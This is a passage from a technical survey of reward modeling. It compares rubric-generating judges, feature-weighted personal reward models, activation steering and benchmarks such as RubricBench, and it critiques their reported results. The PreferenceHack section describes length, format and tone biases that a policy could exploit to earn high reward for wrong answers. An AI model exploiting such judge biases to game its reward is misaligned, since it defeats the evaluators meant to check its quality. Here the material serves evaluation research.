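To show that long rubrics are redundant, Liu, Yan and colleagues also deleted one to three criteria from each rubric in the training data and retrained the reward model. The rubrics came from earlier work, and most had at least seven criteria. Accuracy on a validation set was 95.65% with all criteria and fell by at most 0.42 points after the deletions. So a judge can learn to do without some criteria in a long list. The result doesn't carry over to CDRRM's own rubrics, which may have only two rules.

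The test may also have been too easy to reveal much harm. The 95.65% accuracy is far above these judges' accuracy on most benchmarks. The validation examples probably went through the same kind of filter as the training data, which removes every pair whose rubric leads to the wrong verdict. A judge can do well on the remaining pairs even with an incomplete rubric.

### OpenRubrics: writing the rubric from the prompt alone

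Liu, Yan and colleagues took their 3,000 pairs from *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of about 35,600 examples. GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the collection's rubrics after reading each prompt and the responses in order of preference. It was told to list the explicit requirements as hard rules, note why the better response was better, and turn each reason into a general principle with no names, facts or numbers from the example. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite then judged the responses with the rubric, and a rubric stayed in the collection only if the verdict matched the label.

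Liu, Xu and colleagues trained one Qwen3-8B to generate rubrics from the prompt alone, using rubrics from a larger model that was also given the responses and their labels. They trained a second Qwen3-8B to imitate Gemini's judgements. For a prompt that asks for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs, the generator wrote eight criteria, including the paragraph limit. The judge was instructed to start with the most important objective criterion, so it rejected the longer response for breaking the limit. Two other trained judges preferred that response for its detail.

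The pair of trained models, called Rubric-RM, averaged 70.1% over ten test sets, most of which involve following instructions, and 73.0% with voting@5. An untrained Qwen3-8B that wrote its own rubrics and judged with them averaged 57.7%. Rubric-RM's two larger teacher models, GPT-4.1-Mini and Gemini, averaged 71.3% when they did the same jobs, 1.2 points more than Rubric-RM without voting. Such a small gap is expected from successful imitation, and it suggests that the 12.4-point gain over the untrained model came largely from the teachers.

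Gemini also judged the same items without a rubric and averaged 64.9%, which allows a cleaner test of rubrics. Rubrics by GPT-4.1-Mini added 6.4 points to that average, but nearly half of the gain came from Precise Instruction Following, where the score rose from 13.2% to 42.5%. On the ordinary chat section of RewardBench, the rubrics lowered the score from 89.6% to 79.6%. Prompt-specific rubrics seem to help most when the prompt has strict requirements, and they can lower scores when it doesn't.

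Liu, Xu and colleagues labelled the science and medical pairs by generating several responses to each prompt and ranking them with two existing reward models, one of which was the 40M version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The labels in UltraFeedback, another part of the collection, came from GPT-4's scores. CDRRM's 3,000 pairs probably include examples of both kinds. A method that trains on few pairs can therefore still depend on a model trained on tens of millions.

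### Rubric-ARM: training the generator and judge in alternation

Imitation teaches the generator to write rubrics like GPT-4.1-Mini's, whether or not they suit the judge that will use them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed this with Rubric-ARM, described in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They first trained a generator and a judge, both Qwen3-8B, to imitate synthetic rubrics and judgements, as in OpenRubrics. They then switched to reinforcement learning with GRPO, which samples several outputs for the same input and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

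Each round has two phases. The first trains the judge while the generator stays fixed and writes one rubric per prompt. The judge receives one reward for picking the labelled winner and another for addressing every criterion in the required format. The second phase trains the generator while the judge stays fixed. The generator receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the labelled winner and 0 otherwise. The pairs come from the general-domain part of OpenRubrics, with a new portion for each round.

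The judge is trained first because an unreliable judge gives the generator a noisy signal. If the judge is right with probability p for a given rubric, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a judge that guesses and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Xu and colleagues support this order with a proof that the generator's gradient varies more than the judge's early in training, but the proof holds only if the generator's gradient is large enough relative to the judge's.

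Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the same ten test sets, 4.7 points above Rubric-RM. With voting@5 for both, it averaged 76.2%, 3.2 points above Rubric-RM. Unlike the imitation stage, this stage trains directly on whether verdicts match the labels, so its gain is better evidence that models can learn something from preference pairs that they did not learn from the teachers' text. The gain doesn't show that the rubrics improved, because the judge was trained too.

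Reversing the order of the two phases lowered the average by 2.4 points, and removing the format reward lowered it by 2.2. In both cases, over 70% of the loss came from the small Precise Instruction Following subset, where the score fell from 41.9% to about 25%. With voting@5, the losses on this subset were only 6.8 and 2.4 points, so the two changes may have reduced the judge's consistency more than its ability.

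Xu and colleagues also report a score for Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much stronger model than the Flash-Lite version used for OpenRubrics. As a prompted judge, it averaged 78.5% and beat Rubric-ARM with voting. Rubric-ARM is small and fast, though. It judged 100 prompts in 33.5 seconds, compared with 105 seconds for Rubric-RM, which writes longer rubrics.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) also uses this kind of reinforcement learning to train a rubric generator for long research reports, with three reward signals: whether the rubric ranks the preferred report first, whether its format is valid, and how another language model rates its quality. Only the first signal depends on human comparisons, and the third again lets a larger model's judgments influence the rubric.

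### C2: helpful and misleading rubrics

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a rubric generator without using rubrics from a larger model. They first tested whether a judge benefits from rubrics that its own base model writes. They trained two models as judges, Qwen3-8B and the weaker Tulu3-8B-SFT, each on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback.

Self-generated rubrics lowered the Tulu judge's average over four benchmarks from 55.0% to 52.8%, and raised the Qwen judge's average only from 74.7% to 75.6%. Most of the rubrics barely changed the judge's confidence in the right answer, but some had large effects in either direction that the averages don't show. These effects appeared when Kawabata and Sugawara had GPT-5 grade several rubrics for each of 300 hard pairs from RM-Bench.

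| Rubric | Tulu judge (%) | Qwen judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| High-quality | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Low-quality | 39.6 | 49.3 |

A bad rubric can therefore mislead a judge that would have been right without it. The gain from high-quality rubrics is harder to interpret, because GPT-5 graded them partly on how well they separated the chosen response from the rejected one. A rubric could earn a high grade just by favoring the chosen response, and selecting rubrics this way requires knowing the label.

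C2 uses the labels to sort the rubrics automatically. For each pair, the base model writes 16 rubrics. The method then measures the judge's margin, the log-odds it gives to the labelled winner, with each rubric and with none:

m = log P(labelled winner) − log P(other response)

A rubric is helpful if its margin is positive and higher than the margin without a rubric. It is misleading if its margin is negative and lower than the margin without one. Suppose the margin is 0.5 without a rubric, so the judge gives the right answer a probability of 62%. A rubric that raises the margin to 2, and the probability to 88%, is helpful. One that lowers the margin to −1, and the probability to 27%, is misleading. One that lowers the margin to 0.3 is neither, since the judge still favours the right answer.

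For each preference pair, Kawabata and Sugawara paired the most helpful rubric with the most misleading one. They trained the generator on these rubric pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more likely relative to the worse one. They trained the judge with GRPO to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. At inference, if the judge classifies the rubric as misleading, it compares the responses again without a rubric.

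C2 raised the Qwen judge's average from 74.7% to 78.5% and the Tulu judge's from 55.0% to 58.3%. It uses about 2.4 times as many tokens as a judge without rubrics, but on RewardBench it still scored about two points higher than a Qwen judge that used the same number of tokens for extra votes. Ordinary training on the 5,000 pairs had not improved the Qwen judge, which scored 75.0% untrained, so the same labels were more useful for learning which rubrics to trust.

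The critical judge seems to matter more than the trained generator. On three of the benchmarks, the full system with Qwen averaged 83.5%. It averaged 82.0% with an untrained generator and 81.2% with a judge that wasn't trained to question rubrics. Leaving the misleading rubrics out of training lowered the average to 80.7%. When nine in ten rubrics were bad, the critical Qwen judge scored 70% on the 300 hard pairs, while the ordinary one scored 52%.

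Training improved the rubrics in some respects. Kawabata and Sugawara checked 80 rubrics from Qwen3-8B before training and 80 after, without knowing which were which. The share that relied on vague criteria fell from 34% to 5%, but the share that added requirements beyond those in the prompt rose from 13% to 19%. They suggest that the generator sometimes adds requirements to sharpen the contrast between the responses. CDRRM's rule against bullet points looks like an example of the same fault.

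C2's generator is also given both responses, and one C2 comparison is the best evidence that such a generator can do the judging itself. Rubrics from Qwen3-32B raised the Tulu judge's average from 55.0% to 70.4%, and its score on JudgeBench's difficult questions from 35.8% to 59.2%. By contrast, the fixed rubric from 70 pairs added only 1.6 points to Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench 2. Qwen3-32B probably identified the right answer and wrote questions that pointed to it, since general advice on what to look for is unlikely to make a weak judge so much better at hard problems.

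### Few pairs, but large teachers

| Method | What the generator sees | Training signal | Preference pairs | Contribution of larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDRRM | Prompt and both responses | Imitation of rubrics that recover the label | 3,000, plus 3,000 to train the judge | Qwen3-235B wrote the rubrics and justifications |
| OpenRubrics | Prompt | Imitation of rubrics that recover the label | About 35,600 | GPT-4.1-Mini wrote the rubrics; Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged |
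| Rubric-ARM | Prompt | Imitation, then rewards for correct verdicts | General-domain part of OpenRubrics | Synthetic rubrics and judgements for the first stage |
| C2 | Prompt and both responses | Change in the judge's confidence in the labelled winner | 5,000 | None for the rubrics; GPT-4 labelled the pairs |

None of the four papers includes a fixed rubric among its baselines, so the case for writing a new rubric each time depends on comparisons between papers. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the fixed rubric from 70 pairs scores 93.5% on RewardBench and about 84.4% on RM-Bench when averaged by domain. CDRRM with an untrained judge scores 90.4% and 86.1%, and C2 scores 91.8% and 87.8%. The two scores average 89.0%, 88.3% and 89.8% respectively. Reasoning modes and prompts can make much larger differences than the gaps between these averages. Kawabata and Sugawara, for example, measured 80.1%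 on RM-Bench for Qwen3-8B with no rubric, more than five points above the figure in *CDRRM*.

Prompt-specific rubrics should have their clearest advantage on Precise Instruction Following, where each prompt has its own constraint. Rubric-ARM, with two 8-billion-parameter models and five votes, scores 46.2% on it. Qwen3-32B scores 46.9% with reasoning and no rubric, and 52.5% with the fixed rubric. But it is four times as large as either of Rubric-ARM's models, so these scores don't show which kind of rubric works better. A fair test would try the same judge with a fixed rubric, a rubric written from the prompt, and a rubric written from both responses, each with reasoning on and off.

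## Experiments that fit weights or activations from a few labelled examples

One person will never label the thousands of pairs that rubric generators train on, and a written rubric leaves the judge to estimate how much each criterion matters to that person. Another approach keeps the language model frozen and uses the labels to fit something small, such as 20 weights or a set of internal activations. Some methods need labels from only one person. Others also train on a large dataset of other people's preferences, so a new user's few pairs are only a small part of the data.

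### Weights on named features

*Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Compositional Preference Model (CPM), which replaces one overall judgement with several narrow ones. A prompted language model scores each response on 13 hand-chosen features, such as factuality, readability and repetitiveness, and response length is a fourteenth. Logistic regression then finds the feature weights that best predict which of two responses people preferred.

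With so few weights, the model has little room to overfit its training sample. Go and colleagues fitted two CPMs to separate sets of 10,000 pairs, used one to pick the best of up to 256 responses, and compared the scores that both gave the winner. The scores stayed close together, whereas those of two fully fine-tuned reward models drifted apart as the number of responses grew. In another test, Claude 2 compared each reward model's pick from 16 responses with a random response. It preferred the CPM's pick 74% of the time and the fine-tuned model's pick 59% of the time, although both reward models used the same 3-billion-parameter language model. On a second dataset, the figures were nearly the same, at 58% and 56%.

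These experiments used far more data than fitting 14 weights should need, and someone had to choose the features. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) finds features automatically, without preference labels. Its features performed about as well as the CPM's when there were equally many, and better when there were more.

### How FaRM learns one person's weights

Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025), in *FaST*, adapted the CPM to individual users. Every user gets the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with three or four possible responses, and picks a favourite for each question. The Feature-aware Reward Model (FaRM) learns from these picks in three steps:

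1. GPT-4o reads the questionnaire, without anyone's picks, and proposes 20 features that distinguish the responses. It also describes what the lowest and highest scores on each feature mean.
2. A small language model rates every response from 1 to 5 on every feature. FaRM uses the average rating, weighted by the model's probabilities, so a response with a 40% chance of a 3 and a 60% chance of a 4 gets 3.6.
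3. Gradient descent finds one weight per feature for each user.

If φ₁ to φ₂₀ are the ratings and λ₁ to λ₂₀ are a user's weights, the reward for response a to question q is

r(q, a) = λ₁φ₁(q, a) + … + λ₂₀φ₂₀(q, a)

and the probability that the user picks a from the K responses on offer is

P(a) = e^(r(q, a)) / (e^(r(q, a₁)) + … + e^(r(q, a_K)))

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The fit maximises the sum of log P over the user's picks. The problem is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

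### A fit with two features

Suppose there are only two features, humour and jargon, and a user answers ten questions with two responses each. In four questions, the responses differ by one point of humour and nothing else, and the user picks the funnier one three times. In the other six, they differ by one point of jargon, and the user picks the more technical one twice. The sum to maximise is

3 log σ(λ_humour) + log σ(−λ_humour) + 2 log σ(λ_jargon) + 4 log σ(−λ_jargon)

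It is highest when the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares, so σ(λ_humour) = 3/4 and σ(λ_jargon) = 1/3. This gives λ_humour = ln 3 = 1.10 and λ_jargon = −ln 2 = −0.69. The model can then rank three responses to a new question:

| Response | Humour | Jargon | Reward | Probability of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2.32 | 40% |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2.60 | 54% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 6% |

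Response A is the funniest but comes second because two extra points of jargon cost more than one extra point of humour gains.

The weights are very uncertain after ten answers. The standard error of λ_humour is about 1.15, larger than the weight itself. If the user had picked the funnier response all four times, the best-fitting weight would have been infinite. FaRM avoids infinite weights by running gradient descent for at most 500 steps.

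### Results with simulated users

Thonet and colleagues tested FaRM on two datasets with users simulated by GPT-4o. DnD has 129 situations from a fantasy role-playing game, each with three possible actions. GPT-4o chose an action in every situation for each of ten characters. ELIP has 100 everyday questions with four answers each. Its eight users cover every combination of three preferences: child-friendly or expert, concise or detailed, and humorous or impersonal.

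Each user's reward model learned from 64 picks among three responses on DnD, or 50 picks among four on ELIP. Each pick implies a preference for the chosen response over each of the others, so these are equivalent to 128 and 150 preference pairs. The table gives accuracy with Phi-4-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, as the frozen or fine-tuned model.

| Method | DnD, training (%) | DnD, test (%) | ELIP, training (%) | ELIP, test (%) |
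|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| All the user's picks in the prompt | 83.3 | 45.5 | 50.3 | 30.0 |
| Same, after describing the user in words | 52.0 | 43.7 | 66.6 | 37.5 |
| Fine-tuned scalar reward model | 96.0 | 63.9 | 99.6 | 72.0 |
| CPM with FaRM's features | 72.7 | 66.5 | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| FaRM | 75.3 | 69.4 | 80.6 | 75.3 |

The fine-tuned model memorised its training picks almost perfectly but did worse than FaRM on new questions. The √(d/n) result predicts this, since FaRM has only 20 weights to estimate. But FaRM's lead depends on the language model. With Llama-3.2-3B in place of Phi-4-Mini, FaRM beat the fine-tuned model by 1.3 points on DnD and 0.1 on ELIP.

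Prompting the model with the user's picks did little better than guessing on ELIP. Thonet and colleagues attribute this to the format, which required the model to answer with a response's number. Having the model describe the user first is close to having it write a learned rubric, but Phi-4-Mini is a weak judge and its description was not checked against the labels. A stronger judge with a verified rubric might do much better.

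FaRM's lead over the CPM comes mostly from the averaged ratings. When FaRM used only the most likely whole-number rating, its accuracy fell to 67.0% on DnD and 72.9% on ELIP, almost the same as the CPM's. Increasing the number of features to 40 did not change test accuracy.

Thonet and colleagues also replaced the fitted weights with the average ratings of the responses that the user picked, and accuracy fell to 42.8% and 38.9%. This comparison may overstate the importance of fitting. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so an average is always positive and can't represent a dislike. Subtracting the average ratings of the rejected responses would have been fairer.

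FaRM outperformed the fine-tuned model with 8, 16 and 32 training questions and with the full set, and on ELIP it kept its accuracy with only 16. But ELIP has only eight kinds of user, so identifying a user's kind takes three bits, while 16 picks from four responses can provide up to 32. Real people differ in many more ways, so 16 picks may not be enough for them.

GPT-4o also wrote the responses, simulated the users and proposed the features. It was instructed to vary the ELIP answers in complexity, length and tone, which closely match the three preferences that define the users. The features were therefore likely to capture these users' preferences. A real person might prefer an answer because it avoids a painful subject or agrees with their politics. No choice of weights can represent such a preference if none of the 20 features measures it.

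### Reading and using the weights

For Grog, a reckless half-orc barbarian in DnD, FaRM learned positive weights for physical exertion (0.27), direct action (0.26) and combat readiness (0.26), and negative weights for caution (−0.18) and self-preservation (−0.21). These fit the character, but the largest weight (0.35) was for assessing or reducing risk, which does not. The small model may have rated actions highly on this feature simply because they were dangerous. The features also overlap, so the weights are easy to read individually but may not describe separate preferences. For example, the positive weight on risk assessment could partly offset the negative one on caution.

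The full procedure, FaST, also uses FaRM to guide the training of a language model for each user. In one version, Llama-3.2-3B went through five rounds of generating ten responses per question and being trained on the ones FaRM ranked highest. GPT-4o-mini then rated how well the new responses suited the user, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average rating rose by 0.51 with FaRM's rankings and by 0.43 with the fine-tuned reward model's.

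Grog's questionnaire contained few actions that suited him. At a sorcerer's tower, for example, he could approach cautiously, call for a parley or explore the valley first. After training, the language model had him charge at the entrance. His new actions averaged 3.30, while the questionnaire actions GPT-4o had picked for him averaged 2.87. Weights on general features can therefore favour a response unlike any the user has seen.

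FaRM is also quick to fit. One pass over the questionnaire produces the ratings for all users. After that, fitting weights for the eight ELIP users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning the reward models took about 50 minutes on an A100 GPU. Scoring a new response takes more compute, because the small model has to process it 20 times, once for each feature.

### Steering a model's activations

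The method in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) stores information from the examples as activations, the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. It uses the outputs of attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier parts of the text. The method needs no named features.

The method formats each labelled example as a question about whether a response meets some criterion. It records every attention head's output at the last token of the question and averages each head's outputs over all the examples. To choose which heads to use, it gives each head a probability of inclusion, tries random selections on labelled examples, and raises the probabilities of heads that appear in successful selections. The choice is final after 600 steps. To score a new response, the method inserts the stored averages at the chosen heads and asks the model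 whether the response meets the criterion. The reward is the probability that the model answers "Yes".

The inserted numbers are the same for every response, so they can't contain a fact about any particular one. They are more like a standing instruction, such as "check for harmful content". But the method has far more freedom to fit the labels than FaRM. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the two models tested, has 784 attention heads, and 130 binary labels contain far too little information to single out one selection of heads.

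| Qwen2.5-VL-7B on RewardBench | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot judge | 72.0 |
| Eight examples in the prompt | 74.6 |
| Fine-tuning with a small add-on (LoRA), 130 examples | 73.6 |
| Activations from 12 examples | 76.1 |
| Activations from 20 examples | 76.7 |
| Activations from 40 examples | 76.0 |
| Activations from 80 examples | 76.9 |
| Activations from 130 examples | 77.2 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot, for comparison | 87.6 |

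Using 12 examples gave more than three quarters of the gain from using 130. Since the additional examples helped so little, the examples may mainly show the model which task to do, and it could already do that task to some extent. The gain was largest on reasoning, at 8.2 points, while accuracy on Chat Hard fell by 1.5 points.

The limit of 130 examples applies to each of RewardBench's four sections, so the total is 520. The examples seem to come from the benchmark itself. The sections have 358, 456, 740 and 1,431 pairs, and the published percentages match whole numbers of correct verdicts on test sets with 130 fewer pairs each. The method therefore learned from the same kinds of pairs it was tested on, whereas a general-purpose reward model has to judge unfamiliar ones.

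### A test of length, format and tone

The same paper introduces PreferenceHack, a benchmark for biases that a language model can exploit to get a high reward for a bad answer. Each text pair has a correct answer and a wrong one that GPT-4o-mini has made longer, reformatted as a structured list, or rewritten in a positive tone. A method gets 80 examples of one bias and is then tested on 920 new pairs with the same bias.

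| Accuracy (%) | Length | Format | Positive tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 3.9 | 48.0 | 92.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, zero-shot | 1.4 | 41.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, eight examples in the prompt | 8.7 | 47.4 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, activations from 80 examples | 78.4 | 68.3 | 96.7 |

The rise from 1.4% to 78.4% doesn't show that the model learned to judge correctness. The wrong answer in the length test is longer by design, so a rule to prefer the shorter answer would score very well. Reversing every verdict of the zero-shot judge would score 98.6%. Inverse Constitutional AI reported a similar result on reversed labels, where a few rules were enough to reverse a judge's preferences.

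A model that had learned to ignore length would also do well when the correct answer is the longer one, but PreferenceHack doesn't test such cases. RM-Bench includes them, so testing the steered model on it would show whether 80 examples had removed the length bias or replaced it with a bias toward shorter answers.

The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outside users can't apply it to closed models such as GPT-4o. The paper suggests that the method works best for narrow, well-defined criteria, because a few examples can't represent a subject as broad as maths, which includes everything from geometry to number theory.

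### Learning a starting point from other people

A new user's labels go further if the model already knows how people tend to differ. Meta Reward Modeling, the method of Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, learns this from a training group. It gives each person two weights:

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y)

The method learns two scoring functions, φ₁ and φ₂, on top of embeddings from an existing Skywork reward model. Unlike FaRM's features, these functions have no names. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change any ranking, so each person's ranking depends on a single setting, the relative weight of the two functions.

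Training simulates adapting to a new user. The method adjusts a shared set of starting weights by one gradient step on 10% of one person's preference pairs, then measures the error on that person's other pairs. It then updates the starting weights and the scoring functions to reduce the error after such a step. People with high errors count for more, which is meant to stop the method from serving only typical users. After training, the method adapts to a new user with the same one-step adjustment.

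Cai and colleagues tested this on PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by 1,287 people, and on Reddit summaries rated by 40 people. Half the people in each dataset were in the training group. On Reddit, each of the 20 people in this group provided 100 or 150 pairs, and each new person provided 50. On PRISM, each new person provided about three conversations. The table uses version 1 of the Skywork model, which most of the baselines are built on.

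| Accuracy for new people (%) | PRISM | Reddit, 100 pairs per training user | Reddit, 150 pairs per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork model, unchanged | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One model for everyone, trained on the group | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |

Training one shared reward model on the training group's pairs accounts for more than 80% of the improvement over the unchanged Skywork model. Meta Reward Modeling adds only 0.7 to 1.3 points, and some of that may come from better shared scoring functions. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimiser, whose first step changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, 0.001 for PRISM and 0.005 for Reddit. One such step hardly changes the balance between the weights unless they start very small.

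Accuracy rose steadily as new users provided more examples, and Meta Reward Modeling was more accurate than the other personalised methods at every number of examples tested. When Cai and colleagues removed the shared starting point and learned each person's weights independently, accuracy for new users on PRISM fell to 63.1%, below that of a single model for everyone.

The model's average accuracy on the worst-served tenth of new PRISM users was 37.9% with the extra emphasis on difficult users and 37.2% without it. Each user had only about three test conversations, so accuracy would have been low for some by chance. Scores below the 50% expected from guessing therefore don't show that the model learned the reverse of these users' preferences.

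### Adding response times

Sun and colleagues' In-Context Reward Adaptation also trains on data from many people but doesn't change any weights for a new person. A transformer reads the new person's labelled choices in its prompt and predicts their next choice. Sun and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer has a lasting error with binary labels. The method can also use response times, which remove this error.

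Response times help because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the model of decision-making that Sun and colleagues use, evidence builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random noise, until it reaches a threshold for one response or the other. If choices count as +1 or −1, the gap is

gap = ½ × (average choice) / (average response time)

With a gap of 2, the average choice is 0.76 and the average time is 0.19 in the model's units, so the formula recovers the gap of 2. With a gap of 0.5, both averages are 0.245, and the formula gives 0.5. This method requires averaging repeated answers to the same question, and the theory assumes many annotators with identical preferences. A single user who answers each question once provides a much noisier signal.

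The test on human data used 42 people's choices between pairs of snacks. Sun and colleagues trained the transformer, GPT-2, on choices from most of the participants and treated a small group of the others as a new type of person.

| Labelled choices in the prompt | Labels only (%) | Labels and response times (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| 8 | 62.5 | 66.7 |
| 16 | 63.1 | 70.5 |

With labels alone, doubling the number of choices from 8 to 16 barely helped, but with response times it added almost four points. The transformer also relied on other personal data, since its inputs came from participants' earlier ratings of every food from −10 to 10. It is unclear whether the benefit would carry over to long AI responses, because the time someone takes to choose between two essays depends heavily on their length.

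*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) updates a set of temporary weights from the user's past preference pairs, then scores new responses without the pairs in the prompt. The paper also tests a version that keeps the pairs in the prompt, and concludes from the comparison that the temporary weights retained the relevant preferences.

### How much eight personal choices add

In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) measured the contributions of shared and personal data separately. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens, giving 12,000 labels. On average, two participants agreed on 62.4% of pairs, which left substantial individual differences in taste to learn.

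The method describes a new person as a mixture of earlier participants. It starts by weighting them all equally and asks the new person to compare pairs of screens, choosing each pair to reveal as much as possible about whom the person resembles. After each answer, it increases the weights of participants who would probably have answered the same way. To judge new screens, it finds similar-looking pairs in the dataset and combines the participants' labels for those pairs using these weights.

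Peng and colleagues tested the method on each participant in turn, using the other 19 as the shared data. Accuracy was 61.12% with none of that participant's own choices and 62.05% with eight. Picking one of 19 people takes only 4.2 bits, so eight answers should be enough to identify the new person's closest match, but even the closest match may have quite different tastes. The method still did better than fine-tuning an existing interface evaluator on the same eight choices, which reached about 59%.

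A live study with 12 new people gave a more encouraging result. A language model generated 16 screens for each request, using the person's written description of their tastes, and the method picked one. Its picks won 60.4% of comparisons with other systems' picks. A language-model judge that chose from the same 16 screens using only the written description won 50.9%.

The personal choices may not explain this difference, because the method also had the 12,000 shared labels that the judge lacked. Peng and colleagues didn't include a version that weighted all earlier participants equally, which would have shown how much the eight choices contributed.

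## Tests on hard pairs against human-written rubrics

Strong judges need little help on most general benchmarks, so those benchmarks can't show how much a really good rubric helps. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, made of 1,147 preference pairs in which surface features often favour the wrong answer. Each pair comes with a human-written rubric, so researchers can give the same judge no rubric, a self-generated one or the human-written one, and measure how much its accuracy depends on the criteria.

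### Choosing the pairs and writing the rubrics

Zhang and colleagues took pairs from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3, RewardBench 2 and PPE, a benchmark that contains human votes from the website Chatbot Arena. They kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The prompt has several requirements, some of them unstated. For example, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents implies avoiding jargon.
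- The rejected response looks better on the surface, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has better formatting or sounds more confident.
- Judge models made at least two kinds of reasoning error when they compared the responses.

Two annotators then each wrote a rubric from the prompt, without seeing either response, and a senior reviewer merged the two. Each rubric has two to ten yes-or-no checks, usually four to six.

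| Judge | No rubric (%) | Self-generated rubric (%) | Human-written rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with human-written rubrics than with self-generated ones. The three scalar reward models in the study, all older than Skywork-Reward-V2, scored between 47% and 50%, no better than the 50% expected from guessing.

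Generating more criteria didn't close the gap with human-written rubrics. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini-3-Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human-written rubric, far above its score with a full self-generated rubric.

### What the human-written rubrics add

One user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to notice the missing information, avoid calculating from a guess and ask for the rate. The model-written rubric checks whether the calculation is right, so it favours a response that assumes a 3% rate over the labelled winner, which asks for the rate.

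The same fault is more serious on safety prompts, where a model-written rubric often turns a harmful request into a list of requirements, so a refusal fails every item. Gemini-3-Flash scored 25% to 29% on the safety pairs with self-generated rubrics, compared with 89% to 91% with human-written ones.

Bad rubrics can mislead people too. On a sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators scored 92% with the human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics by Gemini, while Gemini as the judge scored 83% and 54%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main weakness lies in the criteria rather than the judge's reasoning. The comparison supports this, but it doesn't show that people need a rubric, because it has no condition in which they judged without one.

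The annotators may also have known that the benchmark favoured tricky prompts, and so looked for traps such as a missing interest rate. The models had no such warning, because the prompt for self-generated rubrics asks them to break the instruction into testable parts and doesn't suggest that the instruction might be faulty.

A judge can reach the wrong verdict even with a good rubric. In one example, the judge wrote that response B failed a requirement to supply complete, reusable code, but still chose B for its better explanation. In another, both responses failed an essential requirement, so the judge counted the minor ones they had met.

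### Why some judges score below chance

DeepSeek-v3.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored about ten points below chance without a rubric, which is too far below to be bad luck because guessing on 1,147 pairs has a standard error of only 1.5 points. The selection of pairs can explain such low scores. Suppose a judge is right on 90% of 800 ordinary pairs and on 40% of 200 pairs in which the worse answer is longer. It is right on 80% of all 1,000 pairs, but it would score 40% on a benchmark made up of only the 200.

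A score below chance therefore shows that a judge follows surface features when they conflict with quality, not that it is usually wrong. The third condition lowers scores further, because judges similar to those used for filtering will tend to fail on the same pairs. Human-written rubrics would probably add much less than 27 points on ordinary pairs, where judges make fewer mistakes.

The way the pairs were selected also makes small gains hard to interpret. Reversing every verdict of DeepSeek-v3.2 would give 61.2%, a higher score than any self-generated rubric in the table achieves. A rubric could therefore raise a judge's score just by making it prefer long, polished answers less often.

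The low baselines also depend on how the judge is run. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on the same pairs with a very similar prompt and no rubric, and it scored 56.1%, compared with 40.2% in Zhang and colleagues' test. Their five judges averaged 57.3% with self-generated rubrics and 57.4% without. Much of the benefit that Zhang and colleagues found for the weakest judges may therefore come from those judges' unusually low baselines.

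### Auto-Rubric's score

RubricBench includes an outside test of Auto-Rubric, the method that produced the 70-pair rubric. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, Auto-Rubric scored 56.8%, compared with 56.4% for the same judge without a rubric. The difference is about five pairs, so there is no evidence of a gain. On safety pairs, Auto-Rubric scored 28.8%.

However, this probably wasn't a test of the 70-pair rubric. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they configured Auto-Rubric, but they list it among the self-generated methods and report an average of 13.2 criteria per prompt, whereas a fixed rubric would have the same whole number of criteria for every prompt. They may have used the method's software to write a new rubric for each prompt, which requires no preference pairs. Nobody has yet published a clear test of the fixed rubric on these pairs, although such a test would take only one run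 of a judge.

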